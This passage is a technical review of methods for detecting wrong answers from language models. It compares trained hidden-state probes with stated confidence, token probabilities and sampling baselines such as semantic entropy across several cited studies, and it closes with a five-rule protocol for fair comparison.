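Kale tested five open models with about 7 to 32 billion parameters. Before a model answered a problem, Kale prompted it not to solve the problem, but to consider its complexity and possible failures and output a percentage. After the model answered, Kale prompted it for the probability that its answer was correct. In both cases, the probe read the last token of the confidence prompt, just before the model output a number. The table gives mean AUROC values.

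| Task | Stated before | Stated after | Probe before | Probe after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Mathematics | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

The probe outperforms stated confidence by 0.04 to 0.08 when both are measured before the model answers, and by 0.05 to 0.13 when both are measured afterwards. Kale's separate table of gains for the best probes gives slightly higher figures, up to 0.15. Comparing a probe applied after the answer with confidence stated before it would raise the lead on logical reasoning to 0.17. The reverse comparison would reduce the lead to 0.04 on logical reasoning and 0.02 on mathematics.

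For some models, asking for confidence before or after the answer makes a far larger difference than these averages suggest. The AUROC of Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence rose from 0.50 before answering to 0.79 afterwards on mathematics, but fell from 0.77 to 0.70 on logical reasoning.

The matched comparison probably understates what a probe could do. Kale tested only every eighth layer and chose the one with the lowest calibration error on validation data. Calibration error is the average gap between a detector's confidence and the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. A layer with low calibration error may not be the best at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, which AUROC measures. For Qwen3-14B on logical reasoning after answering, layers 8 and 16 have the lowest test calibration error, with AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.78, but layer 32 has the highest AUROC, 0.80.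 The published results for Qwen3-32B also stop at layer 32, halfway through the model, but Mrykhin and Malykh found that model's best layers near the end on other tasks.

Other studies match the stages less closely:

| Comparison | What the probe reads | Layer | Confidence prompt | Probe's AUROC | Stated confidence's AUROC | Same stage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, six models on TriviaQA | last token of the question prompt | chosen on separate TriviaQA questions | separate request for 0–100% before answering | 0.73–0.83 | 0.50–0.64 | yes, but different prompts |
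| Kale, five models, before answering | last token of the confidence prompt | lowest validation calibration error | percentage, with an instruction not to solve the problem | 0.63–0.70 | 0.55–0.61 | yes |
| Kale, five models, after answering | last token of the confidence prompt | lowest validation calibration error | probability that the answer is correct | 0.67–0.76 | 0.59–0.66 | yes |
| Forecasting, Eternis-Forecaster 8B | pooled tokens, late in the reasoning | 21 of 36 | probability in the final output | 0.76 | 0.76 | no, the probe is earlier |
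| Forecasting, GLM-4.7-Flash | average over prompt and reasoning | 28 | probability in the final output | 0.77 | 0.67 | no, the probe is earlier |
| Forecasting, GLM-4.5-Air | weighted average over prompt and reasoning | 18 | probability in the final output | 0.78 | 0.69 | no, the probe is earlier |

In the results of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, the question-only probe beats stated confidence in 33 of 36 combinations of model and dataset. Some of those wins are over a baseline that barely ranks the questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, stated confidence scores between 0.499 and 0.502 on four of the six datasets. A model that gave nearly every question the same percentage would produce such scores, because ties count as half.

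The probe's three losses to stated confidence depend on the layer. On simple arithmetic with Llama 3.3 70B, stated confidence scores 0.91 and the probe scores 0.84 at layer 76, which Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues chose using trivia questions. At layer 32, the best for arithmetic, the probe scores 0.98. The probe also beats stated confidence in the other two cases, both on GSM8K, at the layers that suit that dataset. But finding those layers requires labelled examples from the new task, which stated confidence doesn't need.

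The forecasting results come from *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), in which models read news articles, reason about a future event, and end with an answer and a probability. The probes use only activations from before the final answer, which should favour stated confidence. Even so, the probe ties with stated confidence for Eternis-Forecaster, an 8-billion-parameter model trained for forecasting, and leads by about 0.1 for the two general models.

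The stage at which a probe is applied may matter little for Eternis-Forecaster because probes at the end of the prompt already score about 0.76. When a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family was forced to answer without reasoning, its answer matched its most common answer with reasoning on 67% of test questions. When the prompt largely determines the answer, probing at a later position adds less information.

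A GLM model may write its answer or a probability midway through its reasoning, and a probe that pools over the reasoning can then detect what the model has already stated. After Sarfati and colleagues removed such cases, the probe's lead was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air (95% interval 0.069 to 0.149) and 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash (−0.006 to 0.111). The second interval includes zero, so it is uncertain whether the probe ranks better for GLM-4.7-Flash.

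Comparing only AUROC can also miss a difference in calibration. For Eternis-Forecaster, the calibration error was 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for stated confidence. Forecasts with a stated probability of about 0.93 came true only 70% of the time. A user who needs well-calibrated probabilities would prefer the probe, even though it ranks the forecasts no better.

### Labels for the probe but not for its rivals

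Even when the position and stage match, the comparison is unequal because the probe is trained, while the token-probability scores and P(True) are not. In each run, Orgad and colleagues used 80% of a dataset's training examples, about 8,000 for the larger datasets, to fit the probe's weights and the rest to choose its layer.

Token probabilities and stated confidence also usually get less tuning than probes. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that stated confidence changes with the wording of the request, yet most benchmarks use a single prompt. A comparison can then match a probe on the best of 32 layers against stated confidence from the only prompt tested.

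Labels are often used to recalibrate a baseline's score, for instance with isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing curve from the score to the observed share of correct answers. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* does this for stated confidence and its version of P(True), using the same training and test split as for the probe. This makes the comparison of calibration fairer, but it does little for AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. Isotonic regression can create ties where the curve is flat, but it never reverses the order of two scores.

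Labels help ranking when they show that a score should be reversed. On Winobias, P(True) for Mistral-7B-Instruct scores 0.40 with the short answer, so the model tends to give its wrong answers a higher probability of being true than its correct ones. Reversing P(True) would raise the result to 0.60. A probe learns the right direction from the labels during training.

Labels also let a baseline combine several features, which is closer to what a probe does. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) trained such a rival on features of the text:

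| Detector | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state probe | 0.814 | 0.809 |
| Text features, gradient-boosted trees | 0.778 | 0.773 |
| Text features, logistic regression | 0.755 | 0.738 |

The probe leads the stronger text classifier by about 0.035 AUROC. Against logistic regression on the same text features, the lead would be 0.06 to 0.07, so the type of classifier matters even when both methods are trained on labels. Adding the probe's score to the stronger text classifier raised its AUROC by 0.037 to 0.041. The hidden states therefore contain useful information that these text features miss, but much less than a comparison with an untrained score might suggest.

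Researchers can avoid choosing between a probe and a baseline by measuring what the probe adds to the baseline. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (2025) combines maximum softmax probability, the probability a model gives to its top choice, with hidden states from the answer.

| Model | Maximum softmax probability | Combined with hidden states | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.809 | 0.811 | 0.002 |
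| Ministral-8B | 0.791 | 0.795 | 0.004 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.743 | 0.769 | 0.026 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.650 | 0.829 | 0.179 |

The combined scores differ by at most 0.06 across the four models, while the gains from adding hidden states range from almost nothing to 0.18. Most of the variation in the gain comes from how well the output probability alone detected errors. A researcher would therefore think hidden states indispensable after testing only Qwen3-8B but redundant after testing only Llama.

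*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* adds question difficulty to a baseline of answer length and token confidence. Hidden states from early in the reasoning add little to this expanded baseline when the comparison is between answers to different questions.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that their simple probe performed robustly when trained on as few as 160 labelled questions. But a detector trained on labelled data also learns information specific to that task, which may be useless on the next one.

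### The probe's lead on unfamiliar tasks

Orgad and colleagues tested whether one signal of truthfulness works across tasks by training a probe on each of their ten datasets and applying it to the other nine. The probes rarely had a meaningful lead over the study's strongest logit baseline, the lowest logit among the answer tokens. Without that comparison, the results would look like evidence of a shared signal, because most of the probes' scores were above 0.5.

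Probes transferred mainly between tasks that need similar skills. They transferred to some extent among TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Movies, which test factual recall, and among Winobias, Winogrande and NLI, which test common-sense reasoning. Transfer between TriviaQA and the arithmetic problems worked better in one direction than the other, and Orgad and colleagues could not explain why.

The test was generous to the probe in two ways. For each target dataset, Orgad and colleagues used the token and layer that worked best on that dataset, which somebody with no labels for the new task couldn't know. They also reported

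$$\max(\text{AUROC},\ 1-\text{AUROC}),$$

so a probe that ranked answers backwards, with an AUROC of 0.30, received a score of 0.70. In use, nobody would know to reverse it without labels from the new task. The probe's lead mostly disappeared despite both advantages, which makes this fairly strong evidence that much of its usual lead is specific to the task it trained on.

Probes sometimes beat untrained baselines on new data. The trivia-trained probe of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues beat stated confidence in 27 of 30 tests on other datasets. But stated confidence was often close to chance, and three of the five new datasets also tested factual recall. The lowest logit at the answer tokens is a harder baseline to beat than stated confidence.

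Sarfati and colleagues trained probes on one set of mathematics problems and tested them on AIME and AMC competition problems. The probe read a well-placed token, the last before the model's boxed answer, while the strongest baseline averaged token log-probabilities over the whole response. For an ordinary Qwen3-8B, the probe scored 0.894 and the baseline 0.752. For a version trained to state calibrated confidence, the scores were 0.929 and 0.865.

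The probe clearly transferred to harder problems in the same field. But the comparison doesn't show what the probe adds to token probabilities at the answer, because averaging probabilities over the whole response could dilute any doubt about the result if many of the tokens are routine algebra. Orgad and colleagues found that taking the lowest logit from only the answer tokens, instead of the whole output, raised its AUROC on arithmetic problems by 0.14 to 0.30, depending on the model.

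### When output confidence beats the probe

Contrary to most probing studies, Roy and colleagues found that simple output confidence detects errors better than a probe in all but their smallest models. They measure confidence by multiplying the probabilities of all tokens in the response and adjusting for length. The probe's score is its best across positions 0 to 4 (the end of the prompt to the fourth generated token), at the layer that works best for each model.

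| Model | Best probe at positions 0–4 | Output confidence | Probe's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.677 | 0.645 | 0.032 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.583 | 0.575 | 0.008 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.668 | 0.711 | −0.043 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.726 | 0.749 | −0.023 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.705 | 0.730 | −0.025 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.660 | 0.761 | −0.101 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.671 | 0.752 | −0.081 |

The abstract gives the largest gap as 0.157, for Pythia-6.9B, but the table's figures imply 0.101. The 0.157 figure matches the gap between output confidence and the probe at position 4 alone, which scored 0.604. Output confidence also outperforms the probe in six models according to the text, but in only five according to the table.

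Token position probably explains much of this result. The baseline covers the whole response, but none of the five probes reads past the fourth token. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford", the fourth token is "Connecticut", so the probes would have to predict the error before the model named a city.

The best layer at position 0 varies widely between models, at 9% of the depth in GPT-2 Small, 25% in Pythia-6.9B and 85% in Qwen2.5-7B. For Pythia-410M it is the embedding layer, which Roy and colleagues acknowledge may be an extraction error. If every prompt ended with the same token, that embedding would be identical for all questions, so it could not predict anything.

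Each probe also trained on only about 400 of the 500 questions, compared with about 8,000 for most of Orgad and colleagues' probes. Pythia-160M answered only about 48 of the 500 questions (9.6%) correctly. Scarce labels weaken the probe but do not affect output confidence.

These results support using output confidence rather than an early probe when the user can wait for the full response. They provide no evidence about a probe at the exact answer tokens, and they don't settle which detector is best for flagging questions before the model produces any output. The matching baseline for the earliest probe would be a score from the model's first-token probabilities, which are also available at position 0, but the study doesn't include one.

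### The case for tuned probes

A researcher who wants to know what the hidden states contain, rather than which detector is best to use, needs labels and a layer search to measure it. Training a linear probe finds a weighted sum of numbers already in the hidden state at "ford", and a badly chosen layer would make the information look weaker than it is. Withholding labels or the layer search to match an untrained baseline would therefore defeat the purpose of the measurement.

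Orgad and colleagues say that they did not test every error detector. Their main conclusion is that information about correctness is concentrated in particular tokens. Comparing probes at different token positions supports that conclusion, and all of those probes were trained on labels. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues chose a simple probe to test whether a single direction in the hidden states separates correct from wrong answers, and they note that a more flexible classifier might score higher.

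The defence is weaker when researchers treat the gap between a probe and stated confidence as evidence of knowledge that the model has but doesn't express. Kale takes the probe's lead to show that hidden states contain richer information about confidence than models put into words. Matching the stages rules out one alternative explanation, but the probe also learned how this model's hidden states relate to its errors from roughly 970 labelled answers per dataset. The model had no such feedback when it stated a percentage. If the model is consistently overconfident about a certain kind of riddle, a probe can learn to predict errors on those riddles even if nothing in the model represents those answers as doubtful.

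Kumaran and colleagues' design could help separate these possibilities. At each layer and position they studied, they trained one probe to predict whether the answer was correct and another to predict the confidence the model would state, using the same 3,000 trivia trials for both. If a hidden state predicts correctness well but stated confidence poorly, the model may not be using the information about correctness in that state.

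Collecting labels takes effort, but someone who has collected them to train a probe can also use them to improve the methods it is compared with. In Sarfati and colleagues' mathematics experiment, the model trained to state calibrated confidence had a calibration error of 0.125 after isotonic regression on its stated confidence, compared with 0.143 for the probe, although the probe still ranked the answers better.

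## How do these choices distort comparisons with repeated sampling?

Semantic entropy scores a question, while an error probe at the answer scores a particular answer. In the earlier example, where seven of ten samples name Hartford, two New Haven and one Bridgeport, the semantic entropy is 0.80 whether the user received "Hartford" or "Bridgeport". A probe at the last exact answer token can give each answer its own score because it reads a different hidden state for each name.

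Semantic entropy, like a probe at the end of the question, has a within-question AUROC of exactly 0.50, no matter how high its pooled AUROC is. The choice of metric can therefore determine the result of a comparison before researchers choose a token or layer.

### Scores for questions and scores for answers

Even pooled AUROC puts a limit on question-level scores when the graded answers are random samples. Suppose that a model's error rates on different questions range evenly from 0 to 1, and that a detector's score equals each question's true error rate $p$. Wrong answers come mostly from questions with high error rates, with density $2p$, and correct answers from questions with low ones, with density $2(1-p)$. The detector's AUROC is then

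$$\int_0^1 2p \left( \int_0^p 2(1-c)\, dc \right) dp = \frac{5}{6} \approx 0.83.$$

No score for the question alone can do better on these questions, but a score for the answer could in principle reach 1. This limit disappears if the model always picks the most probable token, because each question then has only one answer.

Which score is better also depends on its use. Semantic entropy can help a system decide whether to pass a question to a person, but choosing between two answers, such as Hartford and New Haven, requires a score for each.

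Samples can still produce a score for one answer. The simplest is the share of the other samples that agree with it:

$$A(y_i) = \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbb{1}[\,y_j \text{ means the same as } y_i\,],$$

where $K$ is the number of samples. In the example, each "Hartford" has an agreement of 6/9, each "New Haven" 1/9 and "Bridgeport" 0. Treating low agreement as a sign of error ranks all three wrong answers above all seven correct ones, for a within-question AUROC of 1. But if the model names New Haven seven times, Hartford twice and Bridgeport once, only two of the 16 pairs come out right, and the AUROC is 0.125. Semantic entropy is 0.80 in both cases. Agreement can rank answers to the same question, but it does so badly whenever the most common answer is wrong.

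The stronger variant of P(True), which shows the model other sampled answers, also scores a single answer. Kossen and colleagues' version also uses a few labels, because its prompt begins with ten worked examples marked for correctness.

Evaluations on supplied answers make the mismatch worse. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) runs the model on each candidate answer and applies the probe there, while its sampling baselines measure how much the model's own completions agree with each other. The exact-string-match baseline scored about 0.50 in 11 of 12 tests, and the text-embedding baseline never scored above 0.541. The study attributes the exact-match result to completions that rarely match word for word.

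The design alone could produce an AUROC of 0.50, even if wording had no effect. If every question comes with one correct and one wrong answer, each question-level score appears once among the correct answers and once among the wrong ones, so the AUROC is exactly 0.50 however well the score measures uncertainty. The study acknowledges that its paired labels give probes a structural advantage and predicts that sampling will do better when detectors are tested on answers the model wrote itself.

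Probes have the same problem when they are evaluated on smaller units of text than they score. *SpanUQ* (2026) evaluates detectors on individual spans of a response. Two hidden-state detectors, HaloScope and HaMI, give only one score per response, so the study assigned that score to every span. It did the same for the sampling baseline SelfCheckGPT-NLI, so none of the three can rank a false span above a true one in the same response. When both had this limitation, HaloScope performed about as well as SelfCheckGPT-NLI without extra samples (an average of 0.820 versus 0.804).

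### Probes that predict semantic entropy

In 2024, Kossen and colleagues tried to keep the benefits of repeated sampling without having to do it for every question. They sampled ten answers per training question at temperature 1, computed the semantic entropy, and divided the questions into high- and low-entropy groups at the threshold that minimized the variation in entropy within the groups. They then trained a logistic regression to predict a question's group from one hidden state of a separate, high-probability response. This method needs no reference answers for training and no repeated sampling once the probe is trained.

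The probes read the hidden state either at the end of the prompt or at the token before the end-of-sequence token. They predicted semantic entropy from both positions, but slightly less well from the end of the prompt, before the model had answered. When Llama-2-7B's prompts included the passage containing the answer, its semantic entropy on TriviaQA fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates also fell, although the probe had never been trained on prompts with passages.

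How semantic entropy probes compare with ordinary correctness probes depends on whether the task is familiar. The table gives the semantic entropy probe's average AUROC minus the correctness probe's. Both probes are applied at the end of the response to detect wrong answers.

| Model | Answers | Same task as training | New task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | short | 0.028 | 0.105 |
| Phi-3-mini | short | 0.021 | 0.099 |
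| Llama-2-7B | short | −0.005 | 0.077 |
| Llama-2-70B | short | 0.013 | 0.079 |
| Llama-2-70B | full sentence | −0.019 | 0.022 |
| Llama-3-70B | full sentence | −0.020 | 0.062 |

Correctness probes and semantic entropy probes perform similarly on familiar tasks, with correctness probes ahead in three of six rows. On new tasks, the semantic entropy probe does better in every comparison. Kossen and colleagues suggest that semantic entropy is easier to read from the model's hidden states because it is a property of the model, while correctness depends on outside facts and noisy grading. A correctness probe may also rely on clues specific to its training dataset.

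Neither probe matched the baselines that draw ten samples for each new question: semantic entropy itself, an entropy computed from token probabilities, and P(True) with sampled answers. The first two need no training data, so a change of task doesn't affect them, while each probe has to generalize from the tasks it was trained on.

Kossen and colleagues did not apply either probe at marked answer tokens. This probably matters little for the short answers, where the two positions nearly coincide. With full sentences, a correctness probe applied at an answer token such as "ford" might match the sampling baselines on familiar tasks. This is less likely on new tasks, since Orgad and colleagues' probes transferred poorly even when applied at the answer tokens.

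The semantic entropy probe at the end of a response may also be unable to distinguish between different answers to the same question. Its training label is the same for every answer the model might have given, and it was trained on only one answer per question, so nothing in its training teaches it to separate Hartford from New Haven. A within-question test would show whether it can, but Kossen and colleagues report pooled AUROC.

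### A layer rule that changes the winner

The choice of layer can determine whether a probe beats repeated sampling. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* includes a sampling baseline called lexical similarity, which measures word overlap with ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, lexical similarity has a mean AUROC of 0.620 over five question-answering datasets. The probe at the last generated token scores 0.725 when its layer is chosen by validation loss, and 0.603 when its layer is chosen by the signal-to-noise ratio of the training gradients.

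With the same hidden states and the same type of classifier, the probe can therefore lead by 0.105 or trail by 0.017. On CoQA, a set of questions about supplied passages, lexical similarity scores 0.678 and beats the probe under all seven layer rules, the best of which gives 0.671. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the probe averages 0.739 even under the worst rule, compared with 0.690 for lexical similarity and 0.714 for EigenScore, the best sampling baseline. EigenScore measures how widely the hidden states of several sampled answers spread.

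The study's description of lexical similarity raises a doubt about this comparison. It defines the score as overlap between the generated answer and "the reference". Taken literally, this definition gives the baseline the correct answer, which a detector would not have in practice. But the study later says it computed the score on the sampled candidate answers, and Sharma and colleagues describe lexical similarity as pairwise agreement among samples.

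The results also suggest that lexical similarity measures agreement among samples rather than overlap with the reference. The study graded answers against the reference, first by exact match and then with a language model as judge, so overlap with the reference should track the grades closely. Yet lexical similarity scores only 0.41 on PsiLoQA for Llama, which is worse than chance. The definition is probably a slip, though the text alone isn't enough to confirm this.

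### What text after the answer does to sampling

Extra text hurts sampling baselines as well as probes. Two samples might read "Hartford. The city lies on the Connecticut River" and "Hartford. Thomas Hooker founded it". They give the same answer, but neither implies the other, so a strict grouping by meaning separates them. If ten samples all name Hartford and each adds a different fact, the discrete semantic entropy is $\log 10 \approx 2.30$, far above the 0.80 of a model whose answers are split among three cities. Extra text also lowers word-overlap scores. Two ten-word responses that share only "Hartford" have a ROUGE-L score of 0.1.

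*Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* tested the remedy by cutting both the graded answer and the ten samples at the end of the first sentence. These are the mean AUROC values before and after:

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.531 → 0.749 | 0.656 → 0.658 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.620 → 0.819 | 0.690 → 0.739 |
| EigenScore | 0.550 → 0.776 | 0.714 → 0.740 |
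| Probe, layer from FEPoID | 0.725 → 0.875 | 0.853 → 0.869 |
| Probe, layer from signal-to-noise ratio | 0.603 → 0.729 | 0.744 → 0.744 |

For Llama, all three sampling baselines gain more than the probe. The gains are smaller for Mistral, which usually stops after one sentence. Comparing every pairing for Llama shows how much a mismatch could distort a result. Each cell gives the probe's lead when its layer is chosen using FEPoID.

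| | Semantic entropy, full responses | Semantic entropy, first sentences | Lexical similarity, full responses | Lexical similarity, first sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the last generated token | 0.194 | −0.024 | 0.106 | −0.093 |
| Probe at the end of the first sentence | 0.344 | 0.126 | 0.256 | 0.057 |

A study that repaired only its probe would report a lead of 0.256 over lexical similarity. When both methods get the same repair, the lead is 0.057, and on TriviaQA it is only 0.017. Comparisons that repair only one method are approximate, because truncation can change the labels.

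The choice of layer affects the comparison even when the text is equal. After truncation, lexical similarity still beats the Llama probe under two of the seven layer rules, by 0.050 and 0.090.

This is the closest any of these studies comes to giving a probe and a sampling baseline the same answer span. But a first sentence can contain much more than the answer, and two samples can name the same city but differ in the rest of the sentence. A study could match the spans more closely by grouping only the extracted names and reading the probe at the end of each name.

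### Trained detectors against ten beam samples

Sharma and colleagues (October 2026) provide a larger comparison, which scores the same responses with sampling baselines and trained detectors. The baselines include semantic entropy, lexical similarity and length-normalised entropy, which averages token log-probabilities over the samples. The table gives pooled AUROC, with different questions in training and test.

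| Model and dataset | Length-normalised entropy | Semantic entropy | Lexical similarity | EigenScore | HARP | ACT-ViT | LOTUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, NQ-Open | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, TruthfulQA | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, TriviaQA | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
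| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, TyDiQA-GP | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, NQ-Open | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, TyDiQA-GP | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

All three trained detectors beat all four sampling baselines in every row. The narrowest margin is 0.02, between HARP and lexical similarity for Qwen on NQ-Open. That row is noisy because the test set contains only about 280 correct responses. Semantic entropy averages 0.59 over the eight rows, and LOTUS averages 0.86.

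Semantic entropy does suspiciously poorly here. It does worse in four of the eight rows than perplexity, which needs only the token probabilities of one response. This may be partly because of how Sharma and colleagues drew their samples. Semantic entropy assumes independent samples, in which an answer with probability 0.7 appears about seven times in ten. They instead ran a beam search with ten beams, sampling at temperature 0.5 from the five most probable tokens at each step, and returned all ten sequences.

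Sampling at the low temperature understates the model's uncertainty. At temperature 0.5, a model squares its probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. If one token determines whether the answer is Hartford, New Haven or Bridgeport, probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. Ten independent samples would then all be Hartford 38% of the time, compared with 3% at temperature 1. Many questions on which the model is moderately uncertain would therefore get an entropy of zero, the same as questions on which it is certain.

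The beam search can distort the counts in the opposite direction. It extends several high-scoring sequences at once and tends to return different strings. A confident model could list "Hartford" in a few wordings and fill the remaining places with cities it would almost never sample. In either case, the share of sequences that name a city no longer estimates the model's probability of giving that answer.

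Sharma and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison with independent samples, so we don't know how much their sampling method lowered semantic entropy's score. It probably doesn't explain the whole gap. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* used samples at temperature 1, and its semantic entropy scores on full responses were also low. After truncation, its probe still led semantic entropy by 0.13 for Llama and 0.21 for Mistral. Sharma and colleagues allowed responses of up to 64 tokens and scored them whole, so text after the answer may also have hurt their sampling baselines.

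Sampling baselines are also at a disadvantage because each of the ten responses has its own label, but a baseline gives all ten the same score, which limits how well it can separate correct responses from incorrect ones. Sharma and colleagues leave these baselines out of their within-question results because they would all score 0.50. They could have included lexical similarity by averaging each response's overlap with the other nine, instead of averaging over all pairs. They also leave out perplexity, although they describe it as an answer-level score, so their within-question comparison contains no untrained detector.

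### Choosing one answer from 30

Orgad and colleagues ran an experiment in which semantic entropy would not help. They sampled 30 responses per question at temperature 1 and used a probe at the last exact answer token to select the response with the highest predicted probability of being correct. They compared the accuracy of these selections with that of the single most probable response, a random choice, and a majority vote, which takes the most frequent answer and so is equivalent to choosing by agreement.

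Each cell gives the share of questions answered correctly, first with majority vote and then with the probe.

| Model | TriviaQA | Arithmetic problems | Winobias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.65 → 0.62 | 0.49 → 0.60 | 0.62 → 0.83 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.67 → 0.71 | 0.57 → 0.70 | 0.77 → 0.79 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.68 → 0.68 | 0.62 → 0.70 | 0.66 → 0.84 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.91 → 0.91 | 0.76 → 0.83 |

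The probe wins nine of the 12 comparisons, ties two and loses one. Its advantage is small on trivia and much larger on arithmetic and pronouns. The two largest gains, on Winobias with the base models, are partly due to majority vote scoring lower there than the most probable response, which scores 0.69 for Mistral-7B and 0.73 for Llama 3 8B. Against the most probable response, the probe's lead falls from 0.21 to 0.14 for Mistral and from 0.18 to 0.11 for Llama.

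In the most striking cases, the model almost always gives the same wrong answer. When asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, Mistral-7B-Instruct named Caerleon 29 times and Blaenavon, the correct answer, once. The probe picked Blaenavon. Orgad and colleagues take such cases as evidence that a model can encode the right answer while consistently giving a wrong one.

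Their breakdown by type of error makes the probe look better than the totals do. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, one category contains questions where the model gives the same wrong answer in at least half the samples and the correct answer at least once. Majority vote scores 0.00 on these questions and the probe scores 0.53, but the category's definition guarantees that majority vote fails. On questions the model mostly gets right, majority vote scores 0.99 and the probe only 0.89. The fair comparison uses the totals over all questions.

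The loss on easy questions probably occurs because the probe's choice depends on the highest of 30 scores. If 25 samples are correct and five are wrong, a single wrong answer scored above the rest is enough to make the choice wrong. Such an outlier does not affect a majority vote. Adding up the probe's probabilities for all samples that give the same answer would take both the scores and the answer's frequency into account, but Orgad and colleagues did not try this. They present the experiment as a way to diagnose models, not as a method for reducing errors.

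Both methods here work on short extracted answers and choose from the same 30 samples, so the comparison is more even than most. The probe still has two advantages. It was trained on labelled answers, and the token position it reads may depend on whether a string search or a language model located the answer.

### A protocol for a fair test

None of these studies compares a probe at the exact answer tokens with semantic entropy over the extracted answers. A test that did so could follow five rules:

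1. **Use the same questions and answers.** Divide the questions, not the answers, into training, validation and test sets. For each question, draw at least ten independent samples at temperature 1, and have every detector score the same responses against the same labels.
2. **Use the same answer span.** Extract the short answer from every response with one method that never sees the reference answer. Read the probe at the last token of that span, and group or compare only the extracted answers for the sampling baselines.
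3. **Compare scores from the same stage.** Mrykhin and Malykh treat detection before and after the answer as separate settings, and the sampling baselines need the same division. Semantic entropy is the natural rival for a probe at the end of the question, since both score the question. A probe at the answer should also face the share of samples that agree with that answer.
4. **Fix every choice on separate data.** Choose the probe's layer on the validation set, and give the sampling baselines the same chance to tune their temperature, number of samples and grouping rule. Then run the test set once.
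5. **Report both metrics.** Give pooled and within-question AUROC, with intervals that come from resampling whole questions. State how many responses each detector needs, because a probe that ties with semantic entropy after one response has saved the cost of the other ten.
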